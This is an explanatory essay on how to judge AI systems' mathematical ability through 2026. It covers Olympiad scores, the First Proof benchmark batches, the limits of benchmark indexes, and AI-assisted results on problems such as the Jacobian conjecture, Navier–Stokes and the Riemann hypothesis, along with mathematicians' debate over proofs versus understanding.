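The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for people under 20. Contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the 2025 problems perfectly and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators graded it by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI's model reached the same level but wasn't officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Dawn reported that five teenagers got full marks that year, so neither model matched the best contestants.

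Greg Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals were not the breakthrough many people took them for. He used difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team, which ran from 5 to 50 for the 2025 problems. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and Google's systems had already solved harder ones. Its specialised system AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, and in May 2025, two months before the medals, Google announced that Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The remaining 2025 IMO problem was rated 50, as only two other IMO problems since 2000 had been, and both models failed on it.

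The exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, where any new ability would have shown up. The medals were therefore compatible with either almost no progress or a great deal of progress in the difficulty of problems AI could solve. Burnham did see an advance in reliability, because each model had only one submission and still produced five proofs without a logical gap. His argument seems right, and it applies to any short exam. The number of problems solved matters less than whether some of them were just beyond what earlier systems could do.

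A year later, models reached the maximum score, so the test could no longer measure further improvement. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect result. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said the rules prohibited human intervention. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

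InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that an investor, Deedy Das, informally tried the same problems on four more systems and reported that all four scored 42. That makes six systems and seven teenagers with the same score. Because 42 is the maximum, the Olympiad can't show which of the thirteen is best or that any system has surpassed the best contestants.

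### First Proof

Mathematicians who wanted a test closer to their own work started *First Proof* (Nelson, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. It poses ten questions from their research that they had answered but never shared. They encrypted the answers for a short time so that no system could find them online. Anyone could try the questions for a week with any AI system.

The first batch was more of an experiment than a test, since nobody formally graded the answers or checked how much people had helped. OpenAI said it had used "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful. First Proof's rules did not allow such help, as noted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* on the blog Silicon Reckoner.

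The organisers ran everything themselves for the second batch, which is described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert checked each proof. The contributors tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten problems on the final list. The organisers dropped two candidate problems because the models had found existing results from which the answer followed quickly.

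Each of four systems then had 24 hours to work on all ten problems without human help. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, with at least two reading each one. The organisers had relabelled the solutions with random animal names. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the correction.

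The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built mainly on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives its score as 6 out of 10, while *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives it as 6 or 7 because some answers were borderline. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without the harness scored 4 or 5. It cost $117 for the whole set, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil.

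First Proof (2026) published the results of the third batch on 14 October. The organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages this time, and introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with at least 0.5 counted as correct, and that a system got zero for a problem if it submitted nothing.

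| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Blind, by experts | Blind, by experts |
| ProofCouncil | No official score | 6 or 7, for $3,186 | 9, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | No official score | 4 or 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |

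The OpenAI model in October was GPT-6 Astra, which ProofCouncil also used. Among the other entrants, a harness called MerLean solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Knowing when not to answer is part of being an expert, and Siege was right on three of the five problems it did answer, a better record than its total suggests.

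The fifth system, Humanize, solved none, at a cost of about $2,000. It ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download. Kimi K3 was also one of the four systems that scored 42 in Das's informal Olympiad run. Models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI were therefore level on the Olympiad problems, but the systems built on them scored from 0 to 9 in October. The harnesses may explain part of that gap, but the Olympiad had plainly stopped measuring a large difference.

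### Grading a proof without a fixed answer

First Proof has known answers, but the referees read the proofs instead of comparing them line by line with the authors' solutions, so a system can get credit for something the authors didn't have.

For example, the third problem in the June batch concerns a weighted sum of random variables, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1, so the average value of the sum is p. The task was to find the values of p for which the chance that the sum reaches its average is always at least p. The authors could prove this for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a connection with a well-known conjecture about sums of real numbers. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil missed the connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of values that appeared to be new. A mechanical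 comparison with the authors' answer would have failed ProofCouncil's answer, but all three referees recommended acceptance with minor revisions.

On another problem, about random processes in time and space, one system found a correct proof that differed from the authors' and impressed the referees. So expert graders can recognize an answer that is better than the reference solution, which FrontierMath's method can't do.

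The referees also found less impressive work. Richard Schwartz's June problem was a variant of his recent theorem on how short a paper Möbius band can be. He had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that a person without it might need years. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof into the new setting, and some reused his labels and terminology without mentioning him. Anyone who saw only the pass marks would have credited the systems with much more originality.

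### What does 9 out of 10 show?

Humans had solved every problem in the October batch before the test began, so even a score of 10 out of 10 would not have shown that ProofCouncil could prove anything humans can't.

The human score is 10 because the organisers accepted only problems that somebody had solved, and each contributor had to solve only their own. The 10 to 9 result therefore doesn't show that people are still ahead. Castelvecchi's headline made the same comparison in June, when it was even more biased against the models because the organisers had also excluded problems that current models could solve easily.

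Mathematicians had taken very different amounts of time to solve the June problems. One problem took only a few hours. Larry Guth, a mathematician at MIT, estimated that he spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on his geometry problem, on which none of the four systems made substantial progress. Three specialists in random processes needed four to five weeks for theirs, and two others worked on a problem about lattices for four or five months. Like the imaginary system that solved ten specialists' problems in a day, ProofCouncil is very probably superhuman in speed and breadth, although the organisers would have to test some mathematicians to be sure.

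The systems had one advantage over researchers. Four of the ten June problems stated the result to be proved, so the systems didn't have to work out whether it was true. Even the open-ended questions implied that somebody had found an answer in a few pages. A researcher with a new question doesn't know whether it has a short answer, or whether anyone can answer it at all. Results are much lower on tests made of unsolved problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 First Proof problems but only 3% of the 68 open problems in the test that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

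Ten problems are also very few. If the batch were a random sample of similar problems, a score of 9 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%, and a score of 7 with one from 35% to 93%. The improvement between June and October looks real, particularly since longer proofs were allowed in October, but the batches contained different problems and nobody knows how their difficulty compares. This kind of test may soon be too easy to settle the question. Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system, so a combination of the entrants would already get a perfect score.

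### Ranking models against one another

One way to deal with tests that become too easy is to combine them with harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges the results of many benchmarks into one scale, so a model that has reached the top score on the easier tests can still raise its overall score by doing better on the harder ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

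These numbers are useful for comparing models and tracking their progress, but they have the same limitation as the ratings of chess engines that only play each other. A five-point difference can be used to compare two models, but no group of experts has been scored on the same scale, so there is no score at which a model passes them. Scoring experts would require finding some in every subject covered and giving them enough of the same tests under stated conditions.

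A single score also doesn't show which fields a model is good at. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September and was ahead on mathematics, but not on software engineering. Of two models with the same score, one could be far above the best experts in mathematics and far below them in software engineering, and the other the reverse.

An index that measures difficulty by how models perform also rates a question as hard if most models get it wrong, even if any adult could answer it.

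A score from a single try also doesn't measure how consistent a model is. If a model makes random errors on 3% of its answers, it will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. The effect is larger on hard problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro, now an old model, solved six of 48 research-level problems each time. It solved eight different problems in total, so it solved only four of them both times. Its score was 13% on each run, 17% if one success in two is enough, and 8% if it has to succeed both times.

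## What does solving an open problem show?

An open problem has no answer key, so a system that solves one has produced an answer that, as far as anyone knows, no expert had. A short argument leads from there to a claim about ability:

1. Able people tried to answer the question and failed.
2. The system answered it.
3. So the system exceeded those people, at least on this question.

In the fifty years before 2026, computers occasionally settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer, but hardly anyone concluded that computers had surpassed mathematicians.

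### Fifty years of machine proofs

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are, using over a thousand hours of computer time. They supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They showed, largely by hand, that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer then checked that it could not contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a slightly smaller map could always be extended to the whole map. People decided what to check and worked out why that would be enough, and the computer did more checking than any person could.

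The Robbins conjecture is closer to what most people mean by finding a proof. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and his students tried and failed to answer the question. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, ran for about eight days and proved that the equations are enough. It combined equations to derive new ones until it reached its target. The target came from Steve Winker, who had shown that proving certain simpler equations would settle the question.

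EQP found a chain of reasoning that good mathematicians had missed for sixty years, and people could follow it afterwards. The program was arguably superhuman at deriving equations of this kind. But most of mathematics doesn't consist of deriving a target from a few equations, and EQP had no comparable success elsewhere.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple such as 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5², is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, too many to try one by one. The three researchers translated the question into a formula with yes-or-no variables, split it into about a million cases and ran a program that rules out large groups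 of colourings at once. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Again, people had supplied the translation and the rule for splitting the cases.

Researchers began using language models to search for solutions to open problems in 2023, with Google DeepMind's FunSearch. The model writes many versions of a small program, a second program scores them, and the best versions go back to the model as examples. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. People had written the scoring program and most of the other code, and the model improved one function.

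Its successor, AlphaEvolve, could rewrite much more of the program but still needed a way to score each attempt. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

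In each of these cases, people had turned the question into one a machine could finish by checking, deriving or scoring. So the argument also needs the premise that the system supplied the step people were missing.

### How hard had people tried?

The first premise can also be weak if a problem is open simply because few people have worked on it. Suppose each expert who tries a problem has a 10% chance of solving it, independently of the others. If five experts try, there is a 59% chance that they all fail, so a system that then solves the problem hasn't shown much. If a hundred try, the chance that they all fail is about 0.003%, so if a hundred serious attempts have failed, each expert's chance of solving the problem was almost certainly much lower than 10%.

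Real attempts are not independent, though, because experts in a field learn the same methods and often share an opinion about the answer. If the solution needs a method from a different field, or if everyone is trying to prove something false, a hundred failed attempts may be little more informative than one.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it shows an ability to search the literature rather than to solve open problems.

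Solving a hard open problem shows that a system is ahead of the experts on that problem, but not that it is ahead in the whole field. Every solved problem has a solver who succeeded where others failed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, after more than 350 years of failed attempts, but nobody inferred that he could do everything other mathematicians could. To conclude that a system is ahead in a whole field, one would want it to solve many problems in different areas, using a method that didn't have to be rebuilt for each.

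### The record of 2026

The 2026 results come much closer to meeting these conditions. The table lists the best-known ones.

| Problem | Open since about | Settled in 2026 | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 1946 | May | Counterexample |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July | Counterexample |
| Navier–Stokes | 1934 | September | Counterexample |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 19th century | October | General proof |
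| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | 1970 | October | General proof |
| 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses | 1990s | October | Faster algorithms |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | General proof |
| Invariant subspaces | Mid-20th century | December | Counterexample |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Mid-20th century | December | Counterexample |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found arrangements with somewhat more pairs and conjectured that, for any fixed exponent above 1, the maximum grows more slowly than n raised to that exponent. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to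 some fixed exponent above 1.

People had tried to solve this problem before. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that calls it possibly the best-known problem in its branch of geometry. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and raised the prize to $500 around 1995. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that the idea that solved it came from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians used related techniques to solve other problems within days, and substantially improved on the model's result within weeks. So the model was ahead of the experts on this problem in May, but they could build on its idea almost at once.

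### A worked case: the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, computing each new number with a polynomial, an expression built from numbers and variables by adding and multiplying. The map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is one-to-one near each point, meaning that different inputs there give different outputs. The conjecture was that the map must then be one-to-one everywhere, with an inverse that is also made of polynomials.

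The one-variable case is easy. The determinant is just the slope, and a polynomial with a constant, non-zero slope is a straight line, which never takes the same value twice. With more variables, the question stayed open for 87 years. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes the partial results and failed proofs from that period.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables in a social media post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its title. He credited the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map and another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The map takes (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

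u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can work out the determinant. Everything cancels except the constant −2, so the map doubles the volume of every small region and turns it into its mirror image. If the conjecture is true, different inputs must therefore always give different outputs.

Now take the input (0, 0, −1/4). The output is clearly (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, and the three outputs are

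u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

That is the same output from a different input, so the conjecture is false. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives that output. A good student could check all of this in an afternoon. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it by computer on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

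Finding the map is far harder. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Their determinant can have degree 18, which gives it 1,330 coefficients. All but the constant must be zero, so there are 1,329 equations in only 360 unknowns. Even if every coefficient had to be a whole number between −12 and 12, there would be about 10^503 maps to try. The mathematician Terence Tao makes a similar count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, and concludes that brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map.

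Tao also explains, with hindsight, why the map works. The expression s²t − t³/4 is the product of three simple factors, t, (s − t/2) and (s + t/2). It can be split in three ways into one factor and the product of the other two. Multiplying the two parts of any split gives the same expression, so multiplication sends three different inputs to one output. The three inputs above correspond to these three splits.

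Multiplication is still one-to-one locally, under a condition that keeps the single factor different from the other two. If the product changes slightly, each factor also changes only slightly, so one can still tell which was the single factor. The remaining steps are to restrict the construction to a suitable three-dimensional slice and to show that polynomial changes of coordinates turn this slice into ordinary three-dimensional space. This works for one type of slice, though Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

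All the ingredients are old, and many experts could have carried out each step, but they had been looking elsewhere. *On the shape of possible counterexamples to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Guccione, Guccione and Valqui, 2014), for example, showed that the degrees of the two polynomials in a two-variable counterexample would need a common factor of at least 16. The two-variable case is still open. The July result shows that Fable, working with mathematicians, found something the profession had missed for 87 years. But we can't tell from the map alone whether that took deep insight or an unusually well-directed search.

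### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit somewhere in a finite time. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that generalized solutions exist, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. People had solved only one of the seven before September 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

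OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes its system's proof that a smooth external force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed while the fluid's total energy stays finite. In the proof, this happens in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The hard part is keeping the force smooth. The force is what remains after several terms in the equations cancel, and those terms become enormous near the breakdown, so they must cancel very precisely.

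The Clay Institute's official formulation has four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one wins the prize. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which say that a flow with a smooth external force can break down. The September proof therefore solved the prize problem as stated, but it left A and B undecided, which say that a flow with no external force always stays smooth. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

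People had supplied much of the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite series of smooth layers into a flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But the forces on the individual layers added up to a force that wasn't smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

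Navier–Stokes is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because two specialists had already found a promising route and might well have finished it in a few more years. But the missing step was still a research problem, whereas Appel and Haken had reduced the four-colour theorem to routine checking.

In the priority dispute, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's models. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster had announced results that he and Alpöge had obtained with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. The Next Web lists the results as breakdown in the three-dimensional Euler equations and in two related systems.

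OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It concedes that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It accepts that the pair were first to prove breakdown in the Euler equations with an external force. Its own result is for the Euler equations without an external force, and it says the proofs differ significantly.

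Even if OpenAI's account is right, the rumour was useful information, because a researcher who believes somebody has solved a problem knows it is worth trying. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the system also had unpublished ideas to work from. But at the time, he and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes result, so OpenAI's system would still have gone further. Their own work also relied on AI, so the dispute doesn't show that people working without it got there first.

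### 372 problems at once

OpenAI's release of 6 October matters mainly for its range. It covers 372 problems in most broad areas of mathematics, which rules out luck and narrow specialization as explanations. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% as fully solved and claims special cases for another 27%. The release covers 90 problems from a list of 500 leading open problems, although AI systems chose the list.

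Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The others include proofs that a statement holds in infinitely many cases, which no search through examples could establish.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the most important of these problems. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which takes a complex number, a point in a plane, and returns another. The points where it returns zero, called its zeros, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the centre line at 1/2. Before October, nobody had proved that any vertical band of fixed width within the strip, however thin, was free of zeros. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8.

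This limits how far the number of primes below x can be from the standard prediction. The new bound is roughly x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would give roughly x^(1/2). There are about 2 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, where the new bound is about 10^21 and the full hypothesis would give about 10^12. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

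Another result extends a 1970 theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions had remained open. Mathematicians had hoped to extend the theorem to fractions by finding a suitable kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among them, but nobody found one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula. It depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate the proof.

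A separate AI result from October refuted two central assumptions of theoretical computer science. One was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The other was about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The standard methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for shortest routes. Decades of work on both problems had produced only savings too small to lower these exponents. Many researchers therefore assumed that nobody could lower them, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

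Even a tiny reduction in the exponent is enough to refute such an assumption. With an exponent of 1.999 instead of 2, for example, a program would save only about 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, which is too little to matter in practice. The result is general because the faster algorithms have to work on every input.

### The Riemann hypothesis

No problem meets the first premise better than the Riemann hypothesis. One way to measure human progress is the share of zeros that mathematicians had proved to lie on the centre line. Norman Levinson got it to a third in 1974, Brian Conrey to two fifths in 1989, and a team of four to five twelfths, or about 41.7%, in 2020. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased Claude model had raised it further during an unsuccessful attempt on the full hypothesis. (Even 100%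 wouldn't prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros don't change the percentage.)

On 20 November Alpöge announced a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, along with a proof of the same statement for a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and proof checkers confirmed it the next day. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that the hypothesis has consequences across number theory and beyond.

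Hours after the announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a draft proof by Stanford researcher Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. The draft covers an even wider family of functions. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) ("AI six weeks, humans twelve years"), Masullo knew of some gaps and had wanted another year to fix them, but people using AI found errors within eight hours. According to IANS (2026), Vakil thinks the problems must be resolved before anyone can accept the proof.

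If Masullo can repair his draft, then a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's advantage on this problem was speed. Alpöge and Claude needed less than six weeks, about a hundredth of Masullo's twelve years. If he can't, nobody has shown that a person could have proved it. In either case, the system surpassed what the best experts could do in a few weeks.

### Two answers in December

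The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which are rules such as rotations and stretches that transform a whole space. The question is whether, for every such rule, the space has a smaller part that nothing leaves when the rule is applied. The answer is yes for spaces with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, as long as there are at least two. The open case was Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions and is the setting for quantum mechanics.

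Per Enflo had built an operator without such a part for a different kind of infinite-dimensional space, but in 2023 he posted a manuscript arguing that no such operator exists for Hilbert space. In December 2026 an AI system built one, so the answer for Hilbert space is no.

AI also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture was that there are no "exotic" spheres in four dimensions. An exotic sphere can be matched continuously to the ordinary sphere of the same dimension, but every match has a crease or corner somewhere. John Milnor had found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. Sylvain Cappell and Julius Shaneson proposed candidates in four dimensions in 1976, but other mathematicians later showed that many of them were ordinary spheres.

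This counterexample is harder to check than the Jacobian one, which anyone can verify by substituting three sets of numbers into a formula. To confirm that a sphere is exotic, one has to prove that none of the infinitely many possible matches between it and the ordinary sphere is smooth, so the difficulty lies in the proof rather than in finding the sphere.

Counterexamples make up a fifth of OpenAI's October results but five of the nine entries in the table. A likely reason is that when most specialists believe a conjecture, they spend their careers trying to prove it, which can't succeed if it is false. Córdoba said that ten years ago nobody believed in breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they break down. Part of the machines' advantage may therefore come from trying both directions, which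 a person rarely has time to do in one career.

### Are the systems only recombining old ideas?

Many of these proofs use methods that people had already invented. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques are used in the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new *sieve*, a tool for counting numbers of a given kind. The Jacobian counterexample comes from multiplying polynomials, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced.

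This is a largely fair description of these results, but it isn't a reason to deny that the systems surpassed the experts, because the experts had the same methods available and had not combined them. Suppose a subject has 1,000 established methods and a specialist knows 50 of them well. The specialist can try 1,225 pairs of methods, while a system that knows all of them can try 499,500. Most of those pairs are useless, and recognizing a good one takes skill, but a system with this much breadth could surpass every specialist without inventing any new methods.

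A more interesting version of the objection is that recombining existing ideas will eventually stop working, because the deepest problems need new concepts. That may be true of some problems, but experts have not been good at telling which. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts, but the proof didn't. Before 2026, many would surely have said the same of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Nobody could read its proof in the days after its release, so whether it contains a new concept is unknown.

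It is also hard to separate the solver's originality from the problem's difficulty. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially difficult for machines, that is itself a discovery. The problems are still just as hard for people, which is the difficulty that a comparison with the best human experts measures.

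### Is a proof the right thing to count?

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields. They object that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians use them as a means to an end. They write that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

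The medallists argue partly from history. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a reliable sign of new insight, because people had no other way to solve one. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument until students could learn it from a textbook. If a machine can produce a proof without anyone gaining that insight, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of it. The medallists also warn that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could ruin the conditions that new ideas need to develop.

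The declaration drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but it also drew objections. Gowers, another Fields medallist, explained his refusal in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Nguyen argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appears with Nguyen's, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals rewarded output for decades before machines became good at it. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at everything else.

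The medallists seem right about what mathematics is for, and their point limits what the 2026 record can show. The record is evidence of how well a system can prove or disprove statements that people had already chosen, but not of whether it understands or explains a subject better than the experts do. Their point doesn't weaken the claim about proving, which the declaration largely concedes.

How much people learn from a machine's proof also varies widely. Tao published his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample the day after the announcement, with some help from an AI chatbot, and number theorists had begun to analyze the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came without an explanatory paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later said the proof would run to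 about 60,000 pages, most of it probably unnecessary.

In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes that mathematicians give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given new proofs. An AI system could compete at writing these explanations too, though specialists would have to judge whether they had learned anything from them.

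## How often do the systems succeed, at what cost, and with how much human help?

A list of solved problems, even one as impressive as the list for AI systems in 2026, is weak evidence without the failures. Suppose two companies each announce that their system has solved 20 problems. One system tried 25 problems and the other tried 20,000. The announcements look the same, but the first system has a *success rate* (problems solved divided by problems attempted) of 80% and the second has one of 0.1%.

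This can happen even if nobody is hiding anything. If 1,000 people each give an AI system one open problem, and it has a 1% chance of solving each, about ten will have a success to announce, and the rest will have little reason to report their failures.

### What the announcements leave out

Adamczewski and Bloom summarise four complaints about the evidence so far that Terence Tao made in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. One is *reporting bias*, which means that people announce successes but not failures. Another is that they often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.

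Tao's third complaint is that outsiders can't tell how much a project's human members guided the system. The users are often good mathematicians, and unless they publish their prompts, readers can't rule out that some of the decisive ideas were theirs. The fourth is overlap with the existing literature. A model may reproduce a published solution or combine known techniques in a new way, as human researchers often do, and it can be hard to say where a given proof falls between the two.

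Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth complaint, that nobody gives different models the same problems. Without such a comparison, we can't tell which model is best or when models first became able to prove these results.

### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026 Epoch AI published FrontierMath Erdős, a test designed to supply the missing figures. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open on his website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that some Erdős problems are central to whole subfields, while others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy, so Bloom looked for the hardest and most interesting ones. His minimum standard was that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

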